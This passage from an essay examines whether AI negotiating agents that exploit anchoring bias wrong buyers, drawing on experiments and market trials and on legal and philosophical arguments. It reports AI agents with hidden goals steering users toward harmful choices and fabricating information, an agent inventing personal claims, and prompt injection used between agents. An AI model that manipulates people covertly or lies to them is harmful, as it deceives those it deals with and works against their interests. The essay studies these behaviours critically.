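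According to both accounts, Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander likens it to a power of attorney. Such a document could address the seller's grievance if it made clear that the agent will ask a high price but will not choose figures to exploit a buyer's biases. He could then accept the possible loss or sell the car himself.

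The document would do less for the buyer, who doesn't sign it and may never see it. She would also need someone to hold responsible if the agent broke its rules. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, on a trial in which Claude agents traded for people, asks whether that should be the organization that deployed the agent, the company that built it or the person who wrote its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that the legal framework for such trading does not yet exist. For human agents, the law partly answers the question, because a seller is generally liable if the agent lies about the car while selling it. But an agent that only opens at $10,000 hasn't lied, so that rule makes no one liable. If the developer has forbidden the agent to exploit her biases, the buyer in version D has to rely on the developer to notice and correct a breach.

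## Tests of AI agents that bargain with people or influence them

The seller in version D leaves the $10,000 to an AI agent. People who think this changes the case usually believe the agent has three advantages over the seller: it knows the research on human biases, it can use that research on a buyer, and it doesn't have those biases itself. The agent could have any one of these advantages without the others. A lecturer can know the literature and still haggle badly, and Wilson's students kept following an anchor after reading a warning about it.

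Software already bargains with people. In 2022 Walmart began using a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not feasibly handle one at a time, as Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recount in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). In most experiments, however, agents bargain with other agents or only advise people.

### What agents know when they name a price

Any leading chatbot can explain anchoring, but it is less clear whether that knowledge shapes the prices it names. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had two of the leading models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bargain against copies of themselves. The seller's cost varied at random between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The sellers' opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of five, whatever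 the item had cost. They would have been spread smoothly if the sellers had worked them out from their costs. This looks more like the habitual opening of version A than a calculated anchor.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares models with people more directly. Researchers had 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical agents play the same bargaining games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, yet they still gained the largest surplus. The language models proposed cautiously and gained about as much in total as the people did. But each kind of player bargained among its own kind, so these totals don't show how a model would fare against a person.

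### Advice with a hidden purpose

There is much better evidence that AI can influence people, though it comes from conversations in which they had asked for help. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 233 participants. Some played a shopper who wanted, for example, a fitness tracker within a budget. They scored each of four options out of ten, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and then scored the options again. One option suited the shopper. The others were a product that probably did not exist, one well over budget, and a cheap one that required a continuing subscription. The rest had to decide how to cope with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work, and their harmful options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

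All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A second had a secret goal: it scored 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Agent | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the best option |
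|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Secret goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful moves in the purchases, 35.8 percent with the neutral agent and 62.3 percent with the agent that had the secret goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

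The list of tactics did not increase harmful choices, more likely because GPT-4o had already learned most of what was on it than because psychological knowledge adds little. Even the agent without the list had each participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before answering. The agent with the list used more diversion and urgency in the purchases and more guilt in the emotional problems. About 4 percent of its replies in the purchases contained fabricated information, so some of its influence came from lying, as in version C.

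At least three quarters of the people who met a manipulative agent called it helpful. In the purchases, 13 percent of those who met the agent with only a secret goal mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 29 percent for the agent that also had the list of tactics and none for the neutral agent. The tactics seem to have made the agent's hidden motive easier to spot. These participants took the agent's word about what to buy, but a car buyer probably would not, because she knows from the start that the seller's agent wants her money. The participants also had no money of their own at stake.

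In a much larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to test Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum such as $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. For a third of them, the model had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. For another third, it had a covert goal but was not told to use such techniques, and was instructed not to deceive. The remaining third read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI.

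On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more often than the cards did, and the orders to manipulate made no detectable difference. In the investment task, both versions made people more likely to reverse their preference and to stake part of a bonus on their final choice. The orders made the model more effective in this task only at strengthening views that people did not already oppose. On supplements, the model was better than the cards at reversing preferences only when it was ordered to manipulate, and without those orders it was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Results also varied by country, and those from India usually differed from those of the other two.

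The researchers used another model to look for manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3 percent of replies when the model had been told to manipulate and 8.8 percent when it had not. Yet the model told to manipulate did not detectably change more minds. This may be partly because models persuade well by honest means. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion in which models succeeded mainly by supplying facts and gained little from tailoring messages to the individual, although another study found that tailored messages worked better. Because an anchor supplies no facts, a model's general persuasiveness is a poor guide to how well it would anchor someone.

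Their definition of manipulation includes exploiting cognitive biases to get around a person's reasoning, and they count the attempt as a harm even if it fails. An agent that picked $10,000 for its effect on the buyer would seem to meet that definition. But the eight cues they counted were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, two ways of making people doubt themselves or their surroundings, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A polite message offering the car for $10,000 contains none of these, so it would pass the test.

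### A model seller with orders to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring in negotiations between two models, one as the seller and the other as the buyer. They took 161 items from a collection of online bargaining dialogues and gave each model a target price. The models negotiated over each item twice under each of three conditions, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition. In the baseline, neither model had any instruction about anchoring. In the second condition, the seller was told to "offer a higher price than your target price at the initial stage". In the third, the buyer was also told that the seller was using this tactic.

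Takenami and colleagues report the results as utility scores. The table shows these scores converted to average positions between the two targets, where 0 is the buyer's target price and 100 is the seller's.

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to open high | Buyer informed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69 | 97 | 83 |

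With every model, the instruction to open high moved the price most of the way to the seller's target. Informing the buyer reduced the seller's gain by about one-sixth to one-half. Like Wilson's warned students, the informed buyers corrected in the right direction but too little.

It is less certain that anchoring caused the whole shift. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 in the baseline and settled at $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. On the measure used for the car sale,

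pull = ($2,450 − $2,150) / ($2,750 − $2,550) = 300 / 200 = 1.5

A pull above 1 would be odd if the opening figure were the only influence on the final price. The seller also came down by only $300 instead of $400. That could be chance in a single pair, especially since the researchers gave the models randomly chosen personalities. But an instruction to use a bargaining tactic may well change how a model concedes as well as where it starts, and the averages in the table would include both effects, along with any tendency to split the difference.

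The instruction required no knowledge of psychology either. A seller model could follow it the way a person follows a parent's advice to ask for a lot.

Takenami and colleagues gave the models a satisfaction questionnaire that people usually answer after negotiating. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o negotiations they read closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening than in the baseline, despite the higher price. They attribute this to the buyer treating the seller's concessions as its own success. A model's reported satisfaction may mean little, but they note that people's satisfaction can also fail to match the price they get.

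### Whether models resist anchors themselves

If anchoring works on a model buyer, that casts doubt on the idea that AI agents are free of human biases. Takenami and colleagues therefore also tested buyers built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, facing a GPT-4o seller, lost about 28 points on the 100-point scale when the seller opened high, close to GPT-4o's 27. When informed of the tactic, o1 lost only 14 points, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. A second reasoning model, QwQ, lost 18 points when uninformed and none when informed. Qwen2.5, the model it was developed from, lost 29 and 14 respectively.

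So extra reasoning helped most when the buyer knew what the seller was doing, and otherwise it didn't help o1 at all. In the experiments on people, by contrast, most of the influence remained after disclosure. An agent that bargained for the car buyer and routinely expected anchors might protect her better than a warning would.

Ríos and colleagues tested newer models and found that the seller's opening price strongly predicted the final price. They scaled both prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's limit. Across 100 games of each model against itself, the correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. They conclude from this that better reasoning does not remove anchoring.

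The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The models chose their own openings, so a model that opened high in a given game may also have bargained harder throughout. The scaling causes a further problem. Take two games in which the seller opens at 50 and the price ends at 45, with a buyer's limit of 80 in both, but a cost of 20 in the first and 40 in the second:

| Seller's cost | Scaled opening | Scaled final price |
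|---|---|---|
| 20 | (50 − 20) / 60 = 0.50 | (45 − 20) / 60 ≈ 0.42 |
| 40 | (50 − 40) / 40 = 0.25 | (45 − 40) / 40 ≈ 0.13 |

The scaled price and the scaled opening fall together, although neither real figure has changed. The openings in this experiment bunched at 50, so some of the correlation could come from the varying costs and limits rather than from any influence of the opening on the price.

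Ríos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompting models to reason step by step failed to remove anchoring, which seems to conflict with the results for QwQ. The experiments make it very doubtful that models of 2024 and 2025 were immune to anchors, but they don't measure well how strongly anchors affected them, and developers have since replaced all of these models. An agent that isn't immune to anchors can still anchor a buyer by naming its figure first, as the seller's agent does in version D.

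An agent is not always the shrewder party, either. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI shopkeeper in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Markets in which agents trade with agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

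Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Among items that sold in more than one market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

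The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 ranked the Haiku market higher. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

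This resembles the car buyer's failure to notice that she has paid $800 too much. But no person in Project Deal was anchored by an agent's offer, because the agents bargained with other agents and the people only read the results. The experiment also did not separate the effect of opening offers from that of everything else a stronger model does. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for it and got $35. The higher opening offer may have helped, but the Opus agent also had several buyers bidding against one another.

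Some employees had asked Claude to bargain aggressively, and one told it to open with lowball offers when buying. The data did not show that aggressive buyers paid less than others. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after Anthropic controlled for this, the instruction to be aggressive had no significant effect. The ratio of the two figures, $6 / $26 ≈ 0.23, is close to the anchoring effect in some laboratory studies. This doesn't show that anchoring raised the sale prices, since people who asked for more may have owned better things.

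Agents can also move from hard bargaining to making false statements without being told to. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, one Claude agent said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and described their tastes to Claude in a chat of about five minutes, and their agents then traded the books. When an agent and its owner each ranked ten books, they agreed on the order of 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well with what they knew, and that the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. It then reran the trading dozens of times with different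 models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. If the same is true of used cars, the seller in version D affects the price more by his choice of agent than by his instructions to it.

Other work has found gains from having the stronger agent, though not always large ones. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more in simulated retail negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. On a $7,000 car that would be $140, far less than the $800 in the example. An agent that ignored its instructions was a bigger danger. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500.

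The largest set of negotiations comes from a tournament run by Vaccaro and colleagues. They invited people around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent bargain with every other over a chair, a lease and a job. An early version of the study, with 253 entrants, covers about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000.

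All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so differences between them came from their instructions. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but took less of the surplus in the deals they made, while dominant agents took more. Petrowsky and colleagues found the same trade-off for ambitious openings between people. The results also show that elaborate instructions can matter a good deal, at least when every agent runs on the same model. Some entrants used prompt injection, which means inserting commands into a message for the opposing model to follow. Human buyers don't have this weakness, so success against other agents may not carry over to people.

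### When a person sits on the other side

Vaccaro and colleagues also let people bargain with the agents. By the time of the early version, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 negotiations per agent, so they had enough data for only about 15 agents. They used the results mainly to check whether people and AI agents formed similar impressions of their negotiating partners, and found a moderate correlation of 0.54. An agent's extreme opening price could have pulled a person's offers towards it, but the researchers did not vary the opening while holding the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed.

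| Study | Who faced the AI? | Did the AI bargain with a person? | Did the study isolate a deliberate anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 people seeking advice | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People discussing policy, funds or supplements | No | No |
| Takenami and colleagues | Other models | No | Partly, through an instruction to open high |
| Ríos and colleagues | Copies of the same model | No | No |
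| Anthropic, Project Deal | Other agents | No | No |
| Anthropic, Project Swap | Other agents | No | No |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Other agents, and 259 people | Yes, in one part | No |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an AI's deliberate anchor on a person who is unaware of it. The case for expecting an effect is indirect but fairly strong. Numbers pull people's judgments toward them even when they are random, and buyers have no obvious reason to be less susceptible when the number comes from software. The experiments also don't show that an AI agent would anchor people more effectively than a person who had read the same advice.

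De Haan and Linde's experiment in Maastricht could test that with a small change. An AI agent instructed to bring the Producer's price down would choose the number that Retailer 2 chose in the original. In a comparison group, a person who had read about anchoring would choose it. The Producer would receive nothing else from the agent, so charm, patience and good arguments could not explain any difference between the groups.

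The result might well have little to do with insight into the human mind. Suppose the pull is 0.4 whoever picks the number, and that people avoid extremes and choose 500 while the agent always chooses 100. The agent would then lower the asking price by 0.4 × 400 = 160 points more than people would, without understanding the Producer any better. A short lesson in anchoring got students in a study by Maaravi and colleagues a better price. An agent that applied the lesson every time, without forgetting it or feeling embarrassed, could gain as much in every sale, even if it understood buyers no better than those students did.

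## Whether an AI agent's knowledge of human biases changes the moral answer

In version B, the seller has read about anchoring and picks the $10,000 opening price himself. In version D, his AI agent picks it. To compare the two fairly, suppose the agent has the same reason for choosing the figure, words the offer the same way, and closes the sale at the same $7,800. In both versions, the buyer then pays $800 more than she would have after an $8,000 opening.

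On these terms, version D seems no worse for the buyer. If the seller's sister, who teaches negotiation, had suggested $10,000 over the phone, few people would think the call gave the buyer a further complaint. The agent may have absorbed every paper on anchoring while the seller has read one magazine article, but if both arrive at $10,000, the agent's extra knowledge makes no difference to the buyer.

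Version D makes it harder to say who is to blame for the $800, but it doesn't make the offer itself any worse.

### Letting the agent choose the figure

A well-informed agent that picks the opening price it expects to earn the seller the most might not open at $10,000. The table uses the pull of 0.4 from the original example and invented probabilities that the buyer stays to bargain. A failed sale counts as no gain, because the seller still has a car worth $6,000 to him.

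| Opening | Price if they deal | Seller's gain | Chance she stays | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | 95% | $950 |
| $10,000 | $7,800 | $1,800 | 90% | $1,620 |
| $11,000 | $8,200 | $2,200 | 80% | $1,760 |
| $12,000 | $8,600 | $2,600 | 60% | $1,560 |

The agent opens at $11,000, and the buyer pays $8,200 if she stays, $400 more than in version B. An agent that aimed only for the highest price would open at $12,000 and earn less, because too many buyers would leave.

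The agent's knowledge now costs the buyer money, but only because it leads the agent to ask a higher price. A seller who asked $11,000 because their father had always asked that for such a car would get the same price from her, and a person with the same table would make the same choice as the agent. So far, the agent's conduct differs from that of the seller in version B only in degree.

That is less clear if the agent's forecasts are about this particular buyer. Suppose it infers from her messages that she hates to break off a conversation and has a 90% chance of staying even after a $12,000 opening. The expected gain from that opening rises to 0.9 × $2,600 = $2,340, so the agent asks for $12,000 and she pays $8,600. She could not have looked up what the agent had inferred about her.

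### The case for no change

Business schools teach anchoring, and in the experiment by Maaravi and colleagues, a short lesson was enough to get students a better price. If knowing the research made a high opening wrong, the seller in version B would be acting wrongly too. An objection specific to version D therefore has to identify something that a well-read human negotiator lacks.

An AI agent has a duty to work hard for its principal, but only by permissible means, since, as Sherwood argues, nobody gains a new permission by hiring an agent. Defenders of the agent can therefore cite this duty as a reason to anchor only if they have shown on other grounds that anchoring is permissible.

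A better argument is that bargainers may usually profit from knowing more than the other side. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, asked when someone who knows that the other party is mistaken about a fact must say so. As Borden (2008) summarizes Kronman's answer in *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, a buyer who has learned something about the goods through a deliberate search should be free to keep it to himself. If he had to disclose it, the seller would take the profit from the search, and people would stop searching for information that benefits society. Kronman saw no such reason to protect information that someone comes across by luck.

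*Laidlaw v. Organ*, a dispute over tobacco in New Orleans in 1815, is a famous test of the question. A dealer named Organ learned, hours before the public, that a treaty had ended the war with Britain and that the naval blockade of the city would be lifted. He agreed to buy 111 hogsheads from the Laidlaw firm at the old price. The firm's representative asked whether there was any news that might raise the tobacco's value, and nobody recorded what Organ answered, if he answered. When the news spread and the price jumped, the firm refused to deliver.

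Kronman argues for protecting the search for information because other people benefit from what it turns up. If a buyer finds out that the local government plans to drain a swamp, for example, his purchase may help put the land to better use. Psychologists spent decades on anchoring experiments, and developers spent large sums training models on the results, but on Kronman's argument that effort alone is not enough to justify protecting knowledge of anchoring.

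*Mistake in Contract* makes this condition explicit by separating productive information from redistributive information, which only helps one party take more from the other. It sets out an economic argument that the law should protect productive information someone worked for, but require people to disclose redistributive information even if they worked for it.

Knowing that asking $10,000 will raise the buyer's idea of a fair price does little except move money from the buyer to the seller, since the same person gets the same car either way. Spending money on such knowledge can even leave both sides worse off. If the seller pays $50 for an agent that anchors well and the buyer pays $50 for a defence that cancels it out, the price returns to $7,000 and their combined gain from the sale falls from $3,000 to $2,900.

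However, some knowledge of people's minds is productive. An agent that works out that the buyer cares more about collecting the car on Saturday than about $100 can propose a deal that suits both sides. Even the forecasts in the table are partly productive, because they steer the agent away from a $12,000 opening that would lose four sales in ten. Knowledge is therefore productive if it creates or saves deals and redistributive if it only shifts the price, whether it concerns goods or minds. Organ's news was itself largely redistributive, because everyone in New Orleans would have it within hours and his head start mainly decided who gained from the rise in price.

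Saul Levmore took the incentive argument further in 1982. Silence in response to a direct question can reveal the secret, so Levmore proposed a rule of "optimal dishonesty" that would let a well-informed buyer lie. The seller's agent might have the same problem if the buyer asked whether it had picked $10,000 to influence her. Defenders of version B can't comfortably rely on reasoning that ends up permitting lies, because their case depends on the seller telling none.

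Kronman's distinction is also a poor guide to how judges decide cases. *Common Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* reports that courts were no more likely to require disclosure of casually acquired information than of information acquired through deliberate effort. Samet (2016), in *Equity as a Vehicle for Law Reform*, argues that neither efficiency nor ethics can justify the English rule that lets someone enforce a contract despite knowing of the other party's mistake. Kronman's argument gives an agent good reason to withhold what it learned by researching a market, but hardly any reason to profit from a buyer's susceptibility to anchoring.

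### Arguments that the harm grows

One agent can serve a great many sellers. If it adds $800 to the price in 100,000 sales, buyers pay an extra $80 million.

Repeating a fair act doesn't make it unfair, so if each of 100,000 buyers has no complaint, they have none as a group. A legislator might still worry about where the money goes. If it goes to ordinary owners, many will hand it back when they next buy a car, but a chain of dealers won't.

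Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, describes manipulation as a transfer from victim to manipulator without explicit fraud or coercion, and would judge it by its effect on people's welfare. By that measure, society loses only from the failed sales, because sellers gain the $80 million that buyers lose. At the probabilities in the table, raising the opening price from $8,000 to $10,000 drives away five more buyers in every hundred. Among 100,000 visitors, that is 5,000 lost sales with a surplus of $3,000 each, or $15 million in total. The true loss would be smaller, since some of those buyers would find another car.

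Repetition also lets the agent learn. If prices for similar cars vary by about $600 from sale to sale (one standard deviation), someone who sells two cars in his life learns almost nothing by trying a different opening price on each. An agent that tries each opening price 50,000 times can estimate the average difference in sale price to within about $7. It still wouldn't know how the next buyer will react, but it would have its own evidence of the average effect instead of relying on a textbook.

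Competition might push sellers to use an AI agent that knows human biases, even if they would rather not. Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, argued that legal scholars had treated biases as fixed features of consumers and overlooked the people who could profit from them. They compared the problem to predicting the result of a psychology survey, where knowing how biased the participants are helps, but knowing that the psychologist who wrote the questions wants an interesting result helps more. Manufacturers similarly design the setting in which people buy.

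Their main claim is that firms can exploit biases without planning to. A firm that takes advantage of biases earns more than one that doesn't, so the market will eventually consist of firms that behave as if they knew the research, even if nobody in them has read it. The same could happen with negotiating agents. Suppose several companies sell agents whose opening prices differ slightly, and car owners keep switching to the one that gets the best results. After enough switching, the surviving agents all open near $11,000, and perhaps none of the programmers has heard of anchoring.

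Hanson and Kysar call this outcome inevitable, but that is too strong a claim for haggling. Sellers can also attract customers by refusing to haggle, and a dealer who depends on repeat business has reason not to annoy buyers. These checks do little to restrain a stranger selling one car. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, expects the pressure to increase as the techniques become more powerful, because older methods changed sales too little to give firms much reason to use them.

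Competitive pressure partly excuses an individual seller, who may lose $800 if his agent holds back while everyone else's opens high. It is a weaker excuse for the companies that supply the agents, because a rule binding all of them would remove the disadvantage of being scrupulous.

### Arguments that the act itself changes

Critics of version D often say that the agent destroys reciprocity. Strudler's defence of bluffing relied on both sides being able to bluff, and the buyer seems unable to anchor software as it anchors her. The experiments on AI agents don't support the simplest version of this worry, since high openings also moved the models of 2024 and 2025. The buyer may still have less chance to recover from the agent's anchor. She can answer a human seller's $10,000 with $4,000 and hope that the seller will meet her halfway, as people often do out of politeness or fatigue, but a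 developer can build an agent that never tires or splits the difference.

Her counteroffer would no longer protect her much against such an agent, and it would be less convincing to say that both sides knowingly entered a contest. But the same is true against a veteran dealer who isn't embarrassed by any counteroffer. The loss of reciprocity is a reason to object to one-sided bargaining, whether the stronger side is a person or a machine.

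An agent's ability to predict a buyer's response reliably makes a more distinctive moral difference. The seller in version B hopes that $10,000 will work. If an agent could forecast this buyer's final price to within $50 for every possible opening offer, her thinking about the car would become one more step in its plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen considers the metaphor of "mechanification", or operating a person like a machine, essential to the idea of manipulation. This metaphor fits such an agent much better than it fits the seller.

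Predicting how someone will act is not in itself disrespectful. A baker can accurately predict that hungry people will buy bread, because they have a good reason to. The buyer in a negotiation has a complaint only if the agent can predict that a number will sway her even though it gives her no reason to change her offer. In that case, defenders of anchoring cannot say that she might have bargained better, because the agent chose the number knowing that she would not.

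No published experiment shows an agent with close to this accuracy. In Maastricht, the pull differed by only about 0.11 between people who scored 0 and 1 on De Haan and Linde's measure of susceptibility. With openings $2,000 apart, that is a difference of about $220 (0.11 × $2,000), so knowing a buyer's score would improve a forecast only modestly. The argument from control applies to agents that someone might build, but it gives little reason to condemn version D as described.

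Calo explains why such agents could be new in kind. A salesperson can look at a customer's watch, judge what he can afford and adapt the pitch, but only for one customer at a time. Mass advertising reaches millions, but it mostly relies on tendencies people share, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo thinks the danger comes from combining personal tailoring with mass reach, which he calls the "systemization of the personal". His example is a firm that raises the price of flowers for a customer because it knows she has just quarrelled with her spouse.

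Because personalization often helps people, Calo would have regulators step in only when the firm's interests clearly diverge from the customer's. That test works for a website that adapts its layout to each visitor, but it can't separate good haggling from bad, because buyer and seller always want different prices. For a car sale, the useful part of Calo's account is its focus on personalization. An agent that opens at $11,000 with everyone treats this buyer like the rest, while one that asks her for $12,000 because she hates to end conversations is targeting her weakness.

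Finally, restraint takes the agent very little effort. A nervous seller might blurt out the highest number he can think of, and one who has read about anchoring can't easily forget it when he names his price. An agent can check hundreds of comparable sales in seconds and explain its figure as easily as it can exploit a bias. Any money lost through restraint is the seller's, not the agent's. The ease of restraint doesn't make anchoring more harmful or change what kind of act it is, but it removes excuses that a person might have had. It also makes the developer's choice more important, since one instruction can change how the agent behaves in every sale.

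### Manipulation without intent

Some philosophers think a person can manipulate others without consciously intending to. This matters for an AI agent, which might seem incapable of manipulation because many accounts of it refer to the manipulator's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it, even if one is unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by showering them with extravagant presents. Joan seems to be manipulating them, though she has no conscious intention of doing so.

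The encyclopedia extends the question to an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase sales. It may well end up with techniques that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A negotiating agent could similarly arrive at $11,000 by trial and error. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does and software therefore can't manipulate. Some philosophers take the middle position that the technology manipulates only in a looser sense or has a "manipulation-like" influence.

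Klenk's idea that a manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows anyone reasons suggests a test. A developer could run the agent twice on the same car with the same sales records, changing only the data on how strongly opening offers pull buyers' judgment. With a pull of 0.4, the agent in the table asks for $11,000. With a pull of zero, every opening leads to a price of $7,000, so the agent asks for $8,000 to keep the buyer from leaving. It adds the extra $3,000 only because of the expected effect on her judgment, which makes this deliberate anchoring for practical purposes, whether or not the agent has anything like a human intention.

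Klenk's later paper, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), starts from the victim instead. On this view, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Klenk asks readers to imagine that Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's belief would be just as manipulated. If a bad dream had given him the same belief, it would be tragic but not manipulated, because nobody would have done him an injustice.

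This lets us say that software has manipulated the car buyer without deciding whether the software has a mind. But we must first show that the anchor does her an injustice. Critics and defenders of version B disagree about whether it does, and replacing the seller with a machine can't settle that disagreement.

If deliberate anchoring does wrong the buyer, responsibility depends on who could have prevented it:

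- If the seller tells the agent to exploit buyers' biases, he is responsible, just as he would be if he gave a human agent that instruction.
- If he asks only for the best price, and the developer knew or should have known how the agent would go about it, most of the responsibility is the developer's. The encyclopedia suggests that an algorithm may count as manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation.
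- If the agent learned the tactic from its sales and nobody could have foreseen this, perhaps nobody is to blame for the first few cases. Anyone who later sees the records and could change the agent, but doesn't, becomes responsible from then on.

In the second and third cases, the seller may have the buyer's $800 without being to blame. If he learns how he got it, he might have a reason to return some of it, much as someone who innocently receives an overpayment has a reason to pay it back.

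### Four standards for the same sale

A developer who wants to limit deliberate anchoring needs a rule that an agent can follow.

The simplest remedy is to disclose the tactic, though experiments on warnings suggest that much of the anchor's pull would remain. Klenk describes Zaire, a marketing expert who recognizes targeted advertisements for baby products but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk finds this influence especially pernicious because it works even though Zaire sees through it.

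Disclosure also has a poor record as a remedy. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, reports that the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure may be the least successful regulatory technique in American law. *Taking Information Seriously* urges contract law to look more closely at the costs of disclosure as well as its benefits. Borden proposes a "Word to the Wise" rule for well-informed buyers that would require a minimal but truthful disclosure. For the car, the most useful brief disclosure would be about prices, such as "Similar cars sell for $6,900 to $7,900."

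A second standard lets the agent open only at a figure it can justify by facts about the car. If $7,900 is the most that a similar car has fetched, the agent can't ask for $10,000. With a pull of 0.4, a $7,900 opening leads to a price of

$7,000 − 0.4 × ($8,000 − $7,900) = $6,960

Of the four standards, only this one reliably removes the buyer's loss, and it costs the seller $840 compared with version B. He could reasonably object that a buyer who always offers too little will push him below a fair price, so the standard should let the agent leave some room for concessions.

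A bigger weakness is that language models can produce a justification for almost any number. An agent could select the three most expensive sales and call them comparable. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the agent choose its comparisons before it considers how the buyer might react, and keep a record that someone can check. Software can follow this procedure, which a human seller could hardly do. The standard would give less guidance for a rare car with few comparable sales.

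The third standard is to use only tactics one would accept if the roles were reversed. A seller who enjoys haggling may say he would happily face a $10,000 opening, but he knows about anchoring and the buyer doesn't. To reverse the roles, he has to imagine being a buyer who doesn't know about it either. It is unclear what an AI agent would accept as a buyer, so the standard has to apply to its principal or developer.

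It works best for people who will be on both sides. Someone who sells one car and buys another gains $800 from anchoring in the first deal and loses $800 in the second, but also faces more failed deals. Using the probabilities in the table, the two parties' combined gain averages 0.95 × $3,000 = $2,850 with an $8,000 opening and 0.90 × $3,000 = $2,700 with a $10,000 opening. Over one sale and one purchase, a person would be $150 worse off, on average, if everyone anchored. A dealer who buys from trade auctions and sells to the public would not see that loss in his own accounts.

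The last standard is restraint towards people who are evidently inexperienced. It would protect a student who thinks asking prices are fixed, but not a lifelong haggler who has never heard of anchoring. Dees and Cramton excuse a bargainer who doesn't know that the other person is naive. An agent that can tell from a few messages how easily someone will give way is dangerous, but it also has a stronger duty to hold back because it can't claim that ignorance.

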